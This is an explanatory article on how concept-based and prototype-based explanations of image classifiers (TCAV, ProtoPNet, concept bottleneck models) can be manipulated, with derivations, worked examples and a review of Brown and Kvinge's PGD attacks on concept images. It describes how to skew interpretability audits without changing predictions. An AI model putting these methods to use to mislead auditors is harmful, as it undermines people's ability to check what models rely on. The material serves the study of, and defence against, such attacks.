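# Adversarial manipulation of concept-based and prototype-based explanations of image classifiers

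## How concept scores and prototype matches explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "red-bellied woodpecker". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers between the pixels and the final scores have no obvious meaning to a person. Concept-based and prototype-based explanations try to give them a meaning that people can understand. A concept-based explanation measures how much a named property, such as stripes, affects the score for a class. A prototype-based explanation shows a stored piece of a training photograph and marks the place in the new picture that matches it best.

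Since 2021, researchers have shown that small, deliberate alterations can change both kinds of explanation, often without changing the predicted class. How the alterations do this depends on how three methods calculate their explanations. TCAV is a test that an analyst applies to a trained network. ProtoPNet and the concept bottleneck model are themselves classifiers, and they compute the explanation as a step in making the prediction.

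All three work on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer produces for an image or image patch, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to measure, for example, how sensitive a classifier's "zebra" output is to stripes. The common tool at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most in one picture but leaves the viewer to guess what those pixels represent. When Kim and colleagues showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers, the workers correctly identified the more important of two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

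The analyst starts with two sets of images. Concept images show a property, such as striped textures, while comparison images lack it and are usually random photographs. The concept images can come from outside the training data, and few are needed. For one class, Kim and colleagues collected 30 per concept from a search engine. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) used 40 concept images and 50 comparison images at a time.

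The network processes the concept images and the comparison images up to the chosen layer, producing two clouds of points in the latent space. A linear classifier then fits a flat boundary between the clouds. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the concept images. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, and logistic regression is another common choice. The simplest method instead subtracts the average comparison activation from the average concept activation. The result is an arrow from "ordinary photographs" to "stripes", which is the clearest way to picture a CAV.

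If the linear classifier separates the two piles well, the layer encodes the concept in some form. Whether the rest of the network uses it is a separate matter, and for that TCAV needs a derivative. Write f(x) for the activation of image x, h for the part of the network that turns this activation into the score of one class, and v for the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept, at image x, is

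S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) gives the slope of the class score with respect to each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds the products. In a toy layer of two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A positive S means that a tiny step of the activation along the CAV would raise the class score. The calculation doesn't add stripes to the photograph, and because S is the slope at one point, it doesn't measure the effect of a large step.

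Kim and colleagues summarize a concept's influence on a class with the TCAV sign score, the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0 as a mostly negative one, and values near 0.5 as neutral. The sign score does not depend on the size of S(x), and it jumps when S(x) crosses zero for an image, which makes it unstable for weak concepts. Brown and Kvinge instead report the TCAV magnitude score, the average of S(x) over the images that the model assigns to the class. The two scores can disagree. If four zebra photographs have S values of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −1.0 for the concept of stripes, the sign score of 0.75 suggests that stripes have a positive influence on the zebra class, while the magnitude score of −0.1 suggests a negative one.

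Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new comparison images each time, and apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. They treat the concept as related to the class only if the test rejects an average of 0.5. In one widely used network, dots scored high for the class "zebra" but failed the test. Brown and Kvinge run a similar test on magnitude scores, using 70 comparison sets and comparing the concept's score with the score for random images.

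The repetition is a sensible precaution, since *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes the choice of comparison images as "rather arbitrary". It guards against an unlucky draw of those images, but all 500 runs use the same concept images, so a fault in the concept images would affect every run.

Analysts also use a relative version of TCAV, in which the comparison images show other concepts. For example, comparing images of stripes with images of dots and mesh gives a CAV for what distinguishes stripes from those other textures.

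There is decent evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a network relies on when nobody is manipulating them. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to rely on the image, the caption or both, and they determined which by measuring its accuracy on images without captions. For the two classes they report, the TCAV scores followed that accuracy closely. The image concept scored high throughout for cabs, while for cucumbers both its score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

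### ProtoPNet: this patch looks like that patch

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead built the explanation into the classifier. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, stores vectors called prototypes, each of which stands for a patch of a training photograph. It scores a new picture only by comparing the picture's patches with the prototypes. They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that most of the later experiments also use.

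The convolutional layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of activations. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a region of the image and holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Every prototype is a vector of the same length, and each species has ten, so the network stores 2,000 prototypes.

For each cell and each prototype the network computes the distance d between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity. As Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, write it, the similarity is

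s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Chen and colleagues use the squared distance d² in both places where this formula has d. This changes the formula's values but not which cell best matches a given prototype, because both versions decrease as the distance grows. The small positive constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. It is unrelated to the perturbation budget introduced below, which is also written ε in the literature.

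The logarithm makes the score rise very steeply as the distance nears zero. With ε set to 0.0001, the formula above gives about 0.7 at a distance of 1, 2.4 at 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at zero. Reducing the distance from 0.01 to zero therefore adds about 4.6 to the score, as much as all the distance before it.

Each prototype now has a map of 49 similarities, of which the network keeps only the highest. The prototype match is that value and its location. For the viewer, software stretches the map over the picture as a heat map and draws a box around the hottest region. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

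The score of a class is a weighted sum of these maxima. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. A final stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies more on resemblance than on lack of resemblance. A red-bellied woodpecker in the paper scores 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. At weight 1, those two matches would add 10.891 to the score for its species. A reader can follow the sum term by term.

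What lets the software show a prototype as a picture is prototype projection. Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It rewards the network when each training image has some patch close to a prototype of its own class and when its patches stay far from the prototypes of other classes. At this stage a prototype is a free-floating vector that belongs to no photograph. Projection replaces it with the activation of its nearest patch among the training images of the same class:

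p ← the patch activation z, from images of the class, with the smallest distance to p

After projection, the prototype equals the activation of a real patch, and the software can display the corresponding region. Chen and colleagues prove that projection does not change the prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9 points. This is a large margin, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why projection tends to be harmless than as a guarantee for a typical image.

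*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of this family of models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the architecture, but the third is an empirical claim. Training uses only the species label of each photograph, with no annotation of heads or wings, and does not require patches with nearby activations to look alike to a person. On ordinary photographs, they often do. Chen and colleagues found that the closest patches to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Hoffmann and colleagues state explicitly that the explanation works only if ProtoPNet computes a high similarity between two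 patches exactly when they look similar to a human.

The prototype layer makes the classifier easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet is at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without the layer, and with some base networks it is more accurate.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) describe and attack two later networks, ProtoViT and PIP-Net. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and measures similarity by the angle between activations. Each prototype covers up to four patches, so the highest possible score is 4. ProtoViT keeps the projection step. PIP-Net has no projection step. It computes a value between 0 and 1 for the presence of each prototype, sums these values with non-negative weights, and afterwards illustrates each prototype with patches that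 trigger it.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where the letters have new meanings. Here g maps the image x to a list of concept scores, and f maps that list to the class. The image can affect the class only through this list, which is the explanation.

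Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for birds, such as wing color and beak shape. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, from which the model grades the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artifact, they can correct that score, and f recomputes the grade. This correction makes sense only if each score measures the feature it is named after, so Koh and colleagues report concept accuracy separately from accuracy on the final task.

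On birds the average concept error was about 3%, but the concept labels are less specific to each image than they seem. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. A model trained on those labels learns the attributes of the species, and training does not reward it for reporting that a wing is out of view.

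The two parts can be trained in several ways. The independent method fits f on the true concepts and g on the images, separately. The sequential method fits g first and then fits f on g's predictions. The joint method trains both at once and minimises a weighted sum of the class error and the concept error. Joint training had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with roughly 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. It also lets the model adjust the concept scores in whatever way improves the class prediction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that concepts predicted by a jointly trained model can encode information about the class beyond whether each concept is present.

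Newer variants do not need hand-labelled concepts. In one, a language model generates the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, supplies the concept scores for training. The explanation therefore also depends on how CLIP scores each image.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Attacks on these methods take their main tool from work on misclassification. An adversarial example is an image that looks almost identical to a natural one but that the network misclassifies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) specifies which changes an attacker may make, usually by limiting how far any single pixel value may move. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to go up or down by at most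 eight levels, which is hard to see.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches within the budget. The attacker computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the goal, moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the helpful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with L for the error that the attacker wants to increase, δ for the change so far and clip for the pulling back,

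δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)))

Hoffmann and colleagues ran 40 such steps of size 2/255, and Brown and Kvinge ran 20. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and always ended at a similar error, which is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attacker can do. They studied misclassification on two datasets of small images, so the result may not carry over to attacks with other goals.

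L can be any quantity with a gradient, such as a classification error, a concept score, the similarity at some place in the image, or the distance between two activations. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) state the general problem for an explanation attack in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. The attacker maximises the difference between the explanations of x and x + δ without changing any pixel by more than the budget or changing the predicted class.

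An attacker who can compute gradients through the target model has white-box access. An attacker without this access may build the change on another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

### Four points of attack

Brown and Kvinge treat a concept method as a function with four inputs: the model, the concept images, the comparison images and the material to interpret. Baniecki and Biecek, who study classifiers with built-in explanations, add interference with training. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey of the wider field, sorts attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. Combining these accounts gives four things that an attacker can alter.

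- The concept images or the comparison images. This concerns TCAV and its relatives; ProtoPNets and CBMs take no such input once trained. The attacker needs write access to a folder of pictures and some model on which to prepare the changes. Brown and Kvinge call the concept images a "single point of failure", because analysts keep one small set and reuse it for many interpretations.
- The classified image. A change here affects the explanation of that one picture, by way of its prototype matches or predicted concepts.
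- The training data. An attacker can poison them so that the model learns a backdoor, a hidden response to some small trigger in the image. The patches available for prototype projection belong here too, since they determine what the prototypes can become.
- The model itself. An attacker with access to the weights can continue the training with a new goal, or overwrite the stored prototypes directly.

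An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, even in networks where the explanation is part of the computation. The reason differs by method.

An attacker can change a TCAV score by altering the concept images. The CAV is not part of the classifier, so a different set of concept images gives a different v, and therefore a different S, while every prediction of the network stays identical. S also depends on the gradient, which the predictions do not fully determine, because the value of a function at a point does not fix its slope there. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a theorem to this effect. If the data lie on a thin surface within a much larger space, one can keep a function's values on the surface and freely choose its slopes at right angles to the surface. Two models can then agree on every realistic picture and still have different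 gradients. The paper covers pixel-level explanations, but the argument extends to TCAV to the degree that a CAV points away from where real activations lie. Changing the image can have a similar effect without changing the model, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed for pixel maps in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

A ProtoPNet computes its class score from the strength of each prototype's strongest match in the image. The score ignores the location of that match, which the viewer sees as a box on the picture. If a head prototype matches the belly as strongly as it used to match the head, the class score stays the same. Match strengths can also change to some extent without changing the score, because a weaker match for one prototype can offset a stronger match for another.

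In a CBM, many different lists of concepts lead to the same class. The scores can change without changing the predicted class until another class scores higher, and for a confidently classified image that can be a large change. The viewer usually sees each concept as present or absent, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. A concept whose score drops from just above the threshold to just below it disappears from the explanation, although the score passed to f has hardly changed.

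## Mathematical analysis of what a concept score depends on

A TCAV score depends on the network, the chosen layer and two sets of images. The simplest kind of CAV is the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and for this kind a short calculation shows exactly how the score depends on the images. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues for using this difference of means instead of a linear classifier, and researchers still use it. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses it to score how landscape features such as roads affect predictions of where species live, and *ConEx* (2026) uses it to build saliency maps for named concepts.

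### The mean and the spread of a CAV

*Concept activation vectors* treats both folders of images as random draws. Two people who each collect fifty photographs of corgis will get different photographs, and so slightly different CAVs. The paper describes each source of images by its mean activation μ and its covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the numbers in the activation vary across images and how they vary together. Let μ₁, Σ₁ and n₁ be the mean, covariance and number of the comparison images, and μ₂, Σ₂ and n₂ those of the concept images.

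The average of n independent activations has the same mean as a single activation, but its covariance is only Σ/n, because chance variations partly cancel. Subtracting one average from the other subtracts their means. It adds their covariances, since chance variation in one folder does nothing to offset chance variation in the other. The CAV v therefore has

mean: μ₂ − μ₁

covariance: Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

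This holds for samples of any size. The two folders play equal parts in it: moving the comparison mean changes the CAV exactly as much as moving the concept mean the same distance in the opposite direction. Putting the mean into the formula for the sensitivity of the class score at an image x gives, on average,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · μ₂ − ∇h(f(x)) · μ₁

So a positive response means that the average concept image lies further along the class's gradient than the average comparison image. The claim that stripes matter for zebras is therefore relative to the comparison images used.

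Any other difference between the folders also affects the CAV. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) found that CAV scores flagged a microscope artifact absent from a skin-cancer model's training data, and traced this to correlations in the images used for the audit.

Under the covariance formula, adding comparison images shrinks only the term Σ₁/n₁. With 50 concept images, a covariance of Σ₂/50 remains no matter how many comparison images are used. Repeated runs with the same 50 concept images do not measure this remaining variation.

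### Other ways of computing the CAV

The original TCAV code fits a linear classifier, so it matters how far these formulas extend beyond the difference of means.

These results carry over exactly to one variant. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) draws the concept vector from the average of all the concept and comparison images to the average of the concept images. The overall average lies on the straight line between the two group averages, so this vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. Its length is n₁/(n₁ + n₂) times as large, where n₁ is the number of comparison images and n₂ the number of concept images. This factor is one half when the two sets are the same size. The TCAV sign score stays the same, and so does the magnitude score once the analyst scales both vectors to length one.

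Ridge regression is a linear classifier that fits the labels +1 (concept) and −1 (comparison) by least squares, with a penalty λ on the length of the weight vector. With the activations as the columns of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, its solution is

v = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ Xy/√n

Here n is the total number of images and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, XXᵀ/n is negligible by comparison and the inverse is close to I/λ, which rescales a vector without changing its direction. The result is then approximately proportional to Xy, the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the comparison activations. With folders of equal size, this again gives the direction of the difference of means. If λ is small, the inverse can turn the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot.

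The support vector machine, TCAV's default, agrees exactly only under strong assumptions. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, and that nearly every image helps determine the boundary. They also computed CAVs both ways in seven networks, using 60 concept images and 60 comparison images at a time. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was between 0.81 and 0.90, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. This is close agreement in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. However, S could still have different signs under the two methods when an image's response is weak.

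Pahde and colleagues explain that the gap arises because a classifier looks for the direction that best separates the two groups, and so also uses variation unrelated to the concept. In their two-dimensional simulation, the concept shifts points along the horizontal axis while unrelated noise spreads them along a slanted line. The difference of means stays on the horizontal axis, but the classifier's direction tilts to reduce the effect of the noise. They also inserted artificial concepts, such as timestamps on skin photographs, into real images. The difference of means lay closer to the true concept direction in every convolutional layer they tested, although the support vector machine separated the groups better. When a classifier is used to compute the CAV, the comparison images therefore influence it through their spread as well as their mean.

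For logistic regression, the mathematics leads back to a difference of averages. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the n concept images fixed and let the number of comparison images grow without limit. Rearranging an identity in their proof gives

v = (n/λ) · (average concept activation − weighted average comparison activation)

A comparison image's weight grows exponentially with how far it lies along the CAV, so the comparison images that most resemble the concept have the most influence. This limit depends on the concept images only through their average and their number, so an attacker who alters these images gains nothing unless their average changes.

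### A worked example in two dimensions

Brown and Kvinge, who attacked concept images in experiments, chose corgis as a concept that should not matter for the class "honeycomb". Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image, and the gradient of the honeycomb score is (0, 1) for every honeycomb photograph. Only the second number then affects the score. Suppose also that the corgi photographs have a mean of (3, 0) and the comparison images a mean of (0, 0.5).

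| Images altered | Corgi mean | Comparison mean | CAV | Response S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (3, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Corgi images | (2, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | +0.5 |
| Comparison images | (3, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (3, 0.5) | +0.5 |

Without interference, the corgi concept is evidence against the honeycomb class, and the sign score is 0. Either alteration raises the sign score to 1 without changing the network. An auditor who inspects only the corgi folder will not detect the second alteration.

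The linear classifier's accuracy also gives little sign of the attack, because the corgi and comparison means still differ by 3 in the first number. The CAV in the last row is only about 19 degrees away from the original, and almost all of its length still lies along the direction that sets corgis apart. The sign of the response depends on a small component along the honeycomb gradient, which is the only component the attacker needs to change. Moving the corgi mean to (3, 1) would have worked just as well as moving it to (2, 1).

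The covariance formula shows why repeating the test does not help. Suppose the second number has a variance of 1 within each folder, and each folder holds 50 images. The second entry of the CAV then has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. The responses of −0.5 without manipulation and +0.5 with it are therefore each 2.5 standard deviations from zero. If the analyst repeatedly draws new comparison sets from a collection that the attacker has shifted as a whole, nearly every run will give a positive response, and the wrong sign will be statistically significant in the t-test of Kim and colleagues.

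An attacker who can alter only some of the images in a folder has a harder task, because averaging dilutes the change. To move the mean of 50 images by 1 while altering only ten, the attacker must move each of the ten by 5.

### An attack on the vector itself

*Concept activation vectors* follows its formulas with an attack on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, the attacker picks an unwanted sign for S, then searches for the vector v that gives S that sign on as few images as possible. The search needs a slope, which a plain count lacks, so the attack replaces each yes or no with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. As printed, the objective multiplies v by the activations of each class, but S multiplies v by gradients, so the attacker would have to use the gradients to control S.

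The evidence consists of histograms of S for three classes in one layer, under two choices of signs. The paper reports neither a success rate nor the distance between the manipulated vector and an unmanipulated CAV.

The search optimises the vector v directly. It changes neither the concept images nor the comparison images, and nothing in the objective keeps v close to a CAV that a set of photographs could produce. Without that restriction, success isn't surprising. If the images' gradients are linearly independent, a vector exists for any desired pattern of signs, and the gradients can easily be independent when the layer has more activations than there are images. The paper presents the attack as showing how strongly a CAV depends on the comparison images. That dependence follows from the formula for the mean, but the experiment doesn't test it. To produce a given v, the comparison images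 would need a mean of μ₂ − v, and there may be no set of pictures with that mean. As it stands, the attack would work only against an analyst who accepts a ready-made CAV from someone else.

An attacker can use the theory to choose how to shift the difference between the two means. Shifting it by a vector d changes each image's response by ∇h(f(x)) · d. In the worked example, every honeycomb photograph has the same gradient, so one shift flips the sign of all their responses. In a real network the gradients differ, and a shift changes the sign score substantially only if it has a similar effect on many images.

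The layers below determine whether the attacker can produce d by changing pixels, and the formulas take those layers as given. Settling the question would require a limit on how far a given pixel change can move an activation, like the limits some defences calculate for prototype distances. If the mean can move by at most r, then S can change by at most r times the length of the gradient, and any response larger than that would keep its sign. Neither *Concept activation vectors* nor Wenkmann and Garreau calculate such a limit for CAVs. Their covariances also assume independent draws, an assumption that fails if an attacker chooses images to work together. The evidence for a practical threat therefore comes from experiments with altered images, such as those of Brown and Kvinge.

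### Why the sign score jumps, and a smoother alternative

The sign score is unstable for weak concepts even when neither folder has been manipulated, because each image counts as either 1 or 0. Schnoor and colleagues model the response of a single image as a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ²/N, where m is the response that unlimited data would give and N is the number of images used to compute the CAV. The probability that an image counts as 1 is then Φ(√N · m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

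With σ = 1 and a weakly positive concept (m = 0.1), the vote is positive 74% of the time with 40 images and 98% of the time with 400, so more data makes the vote more reliable. For a neutral concept (m = 0), the vote is positive half the time at any N. The response gets closer to zero as N grows, but its sign is still random for each new CAV. The variance of the vote therefore stays at 1/4, the highest possible for a score between 0 and 1.

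Averaging over a class may not remove the problem, because all its images share one CAV and the signs of the borderline ones can flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau observed this in experiments on images, text and tables, where the variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N but the variance of the sign score stayed about the same in most settings.

Their remedy is to average the scores of many CAVs, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed supply of images into s batches makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average towards 0.5. In the example above, one CAV from 400 images gives an expected vote of 0.98, but ten CAVs from 40 images each give an average of only 0.74. They recommend a single CAV from all the images, with a smooth vote in place of the yes/no vote:

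Φ(κ · S/τ)

The number τ is the standard deviation of S due to the choice of images. The covariance formula gives τ² = ∇hᵀ(Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂)∇h, which differs from image to image. The constant κ sets the steepness of the curve. With κ = 1 and no prior assumption about the response, the vote is the probability that the true response is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average over s batches and no larger variance. For a neutral concept, the variance of a single image's vote is about a third lower. With a very large κ, the vote becomes yes/no again. If τ is 0.2, a change in S from −0.02 to +0.02 flips a yes/no vote from 0 to 1, but with κ = 1 it moves the smooth vote only from 0.46 to 0.54.

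Schnoor and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, with ten attributes, ten bird species and three training runs of the classifier. They recomputed the CAV 250 times for each setting, from 40, 160 or 400 images. The yes/no score varied most between repetitions, and the smooth score matched to the batch average varied least, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. An analyst who only wants to know which attributes matter most would therefore learn much the same from either score. The choice of score matters more for judging how far to trust a borderline result.

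The same experiment shows an error that smoothing can't correct. Some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others, so a CAV computed from photographs pooled across species partly captures the difference between species. The researchers built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging over species. The share of images with a positive response often differed considerably between the two references. For some smooth scores, the error against the species-balanced reference rose slightly as N grew. With less random noise in the CAV, the systematic difference between the two directions became easier to see.

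An attacker who shifts one of the means introduces a systematic difference of the same kind. Schnoor and colleagues did not test their score against an attacker. In the corgi example, with τ = 0.2 and κ = 1, a manipulation that changes the response from −0.5 to +0.5 would raise the smooth score from 0.006 to 0.994. Smoothing weakens only attacks that move the response just past zero, so the attacker has to move the mean further. More images from the same altered source increase the false confidence. Using 200 in each folder would halve τ and raise the manipulated score above 0.999999.

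## Attack experiments on the images that define a concept

The formulas show how a TCAV score changes when the mean activation of the concept images shifts, but not whether an attacker can shift that mean with changes too small to notice. Brown and Kvinge tested this on trained networks in a study they first released in 2021 and published in a workshop version in 2023. They slightly altered every image in the small set that defines a concept, then ran TCAV again.

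### How the attack moves a concept image

The attacker first picks a destination in the latent space. In the untargeted version, the aim is to make an important concept look unimportant. The attacker passes 1,000 random photographs through the network and averages their activations at one layer. This average, μ, represents pictures that have nothing to do with the concept. For each concept image x separately, PGD then looks for the change δ that minimises

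‖f(x + δ) − μ‖

while keeping every entry of δ within the perturbation budget. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the search brings the activation of the altered picture as close to μ as the budget allows.

In the targeted version, μ is the average activation of images of a second concept that does matter for the class. If the attacker moves corgi photographs towards the average for honeycomb textures, the resulting CAV points partly towards honeycomb textures, but the analyst still reads the score as the importance of corgis.

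Neither version can change a prediction, because the attacker doesn't alter the network or the photographs it classifies. Measuring the classifier's accuracy therefore won't reveal the attack.

In the threat model in their appendix, Brown and Kvinge define the attacker's goal by the output of the explanation tool. An untargeted attacker wants the explanations before and after the attack to differ as much as possible. A targeted attacker wants the explanation for one concept to be as close as possible to the explanation for another. The distance to μ is a stand-in for both goals. Because it involves neither the class nor the TCAV score, the attacker doesn't need to know which class the analyst will ask about, or even which tool the analyst will use, provided the tool fits a linear boundary between two sets of activations.

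Their example is a stop sign classifier. An attacker could make "red" look irrelevant or "blue sky" look important, and either change would make a sound model appear unreliable. The untargeted attack might also hide a concept that a model shouldn't be using, but they did not test that.

The targeted and untargeted versions affect the CAV differently. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the corgi mean was (3, 0), the comparison mean was (0, 0.5), and only the second number affected the honeycomb score. Suppose honeycomb textures have a mean of (0, 4). A targeted attack that moves the corgi mean a quarter of the way toward the honeycomb mean, to (2.25, 1), changes the response from −0.5 to +0.5. An untargeted attack that moves the corgi mean halfway to the comparison mean gives a CAV of (1.5, −0.25), which points in the same direction as before but is half as long. The response keeps its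 sign and shrinks to −0.25. If the analyst scales each CAV to length one, the response doesn't change.

Brown and Kvinge used random photographs both as the target of the attack and as the comparison images, so pushing the concept images' activations straight toward the target would mostly shorten the CAV. To change the CAV's direction, the altered pixels must also move the activations sideways. Some sideways movement is likely, because an attacker who can make only small changes to pixels can rarely move an activation along an exact line.

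### Effects on TCAV scores

Most of the experiments used InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The concept images came from ImageNet or from a dataset of textures. Brown and Kvinge computed the TCAV magnitude score for 40 concept images against each of 70 sets of 50 random photographs. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps.

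For the untargeted attack, they paired concepts with obviously related classes: "striped" with zebra, "honeycombed" with honeycomb, and "scaly" with four kinds of snake. They also attacked a ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs, using three bill shapes and the primary color red as concepts and 70 species as classes.

The attack made "scaly" look less important for all the snakes. An analyst who didn't know about the attack would conclude that the network relies little on scales to recognise a snake. The size of the drop depended on the class and the layer. For the green snake, the score fell only marginally at layer mixed3b but much further at the next layer, mixed4a. The attack also changed the scores of the bird attributes for the Brewer's blackbird. The 95% confidence intervals in the plots come from the 70 comparison sets, so they reflect only the variation due to the choice of comparison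 images.

The most detailed figures are for stripes and zebras. The columns below are four layers of InceptionV1, from earlier to later.

| "Striped" images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Most effective attack aimed at another layer | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

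The second row is a control in which Brown and Kvinge added Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a normal distribution) to the same concept images. Any drop it causes is damage that an attacker could do without a model or a search. At mixed3b, noise lowered the score by 0.28, more than half of the 0.51 that the attack achieved. At the other three layers, it lowered the score by 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01, compared with 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 for the attack. So for TCAV, most of the effect comes from the optimised change rather than from simply disturbing the images.

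Two gaps in the reporting weaken this conclusion a little. Brown and Kvinge do not give the strength of the noise, and noise much weaker than the attack would make the attack look more effective than it is. They also don't list the scores of random image sets alongside these figures, although their significance test compares a concept with such sets, so the table shows how far the score fell but not whether "striped" would have failed the test at each layer.

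Noise has an effect because only the concept images contain it, so the linear classifier can separate the two folders partly by their noise. The CAV then points partly towards "noisy" as well as towards "striped". An attack also leaves a fine pattern on every concept image and on no comparison image, so some of its effect may arise in the same way. Adding equal noise to the comparison images would help to show how much this imbalance contributes, but the study did not include such a test.

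Relative TCAV, which contrasts one concept with others, was vulnerable too. Before the attack, "striped" scored as more important for zebras than "dotted" or "zigzagged". After an untargeted attack on the striped images, "dotted" scored far higher than "striped" at all three layers tested. "Zigzagged" scored clearly higher than "striped" at one layer and slightly higher at the other two.

For the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge chose three concepts that should have nothing to do with honeycombs: corgis, dumbbells and a bubbly texture. They pushed each towards the average activation of the "honeycombed" texture. All three concepts' scores for the honeycomb class rose, and the concepts appeared important at all six layers examined.

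The targeted results are better evidence of control than the untargeted ones. Almost any damage to the concept images might weaken the link between stripes and zebras, but the targeted attack moved three unrelated concepts in a chosen direction. Random noise lowered the score for stripes at every layer in the table, so it seems unlikely to raise a score. However, noise could affect the honeycomb class differently, perhaps because the network responds to fine texture, and Brown and Kvinge report no noise control for the targeted attack.

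### Transfer to other layers and other networks

An attacker may not know which layer the analyst will examine. Brown and Kvinge therefore aimed attacks at six hidden layers and at the network's output, and measured the TCAV score for stripes at four layers after each attack. All 28 attacked scores were between 0.17 and 0.44, while the lowest score with random noise was 0.61. At each of the four layers, an attack aimed elsewhere lowered the score more than the attack aimed at that layer. This makes sense because the attack changes pixels, which affects every layer. So getting the same answer from TCAV at several layers should give an analyst little reassurance.

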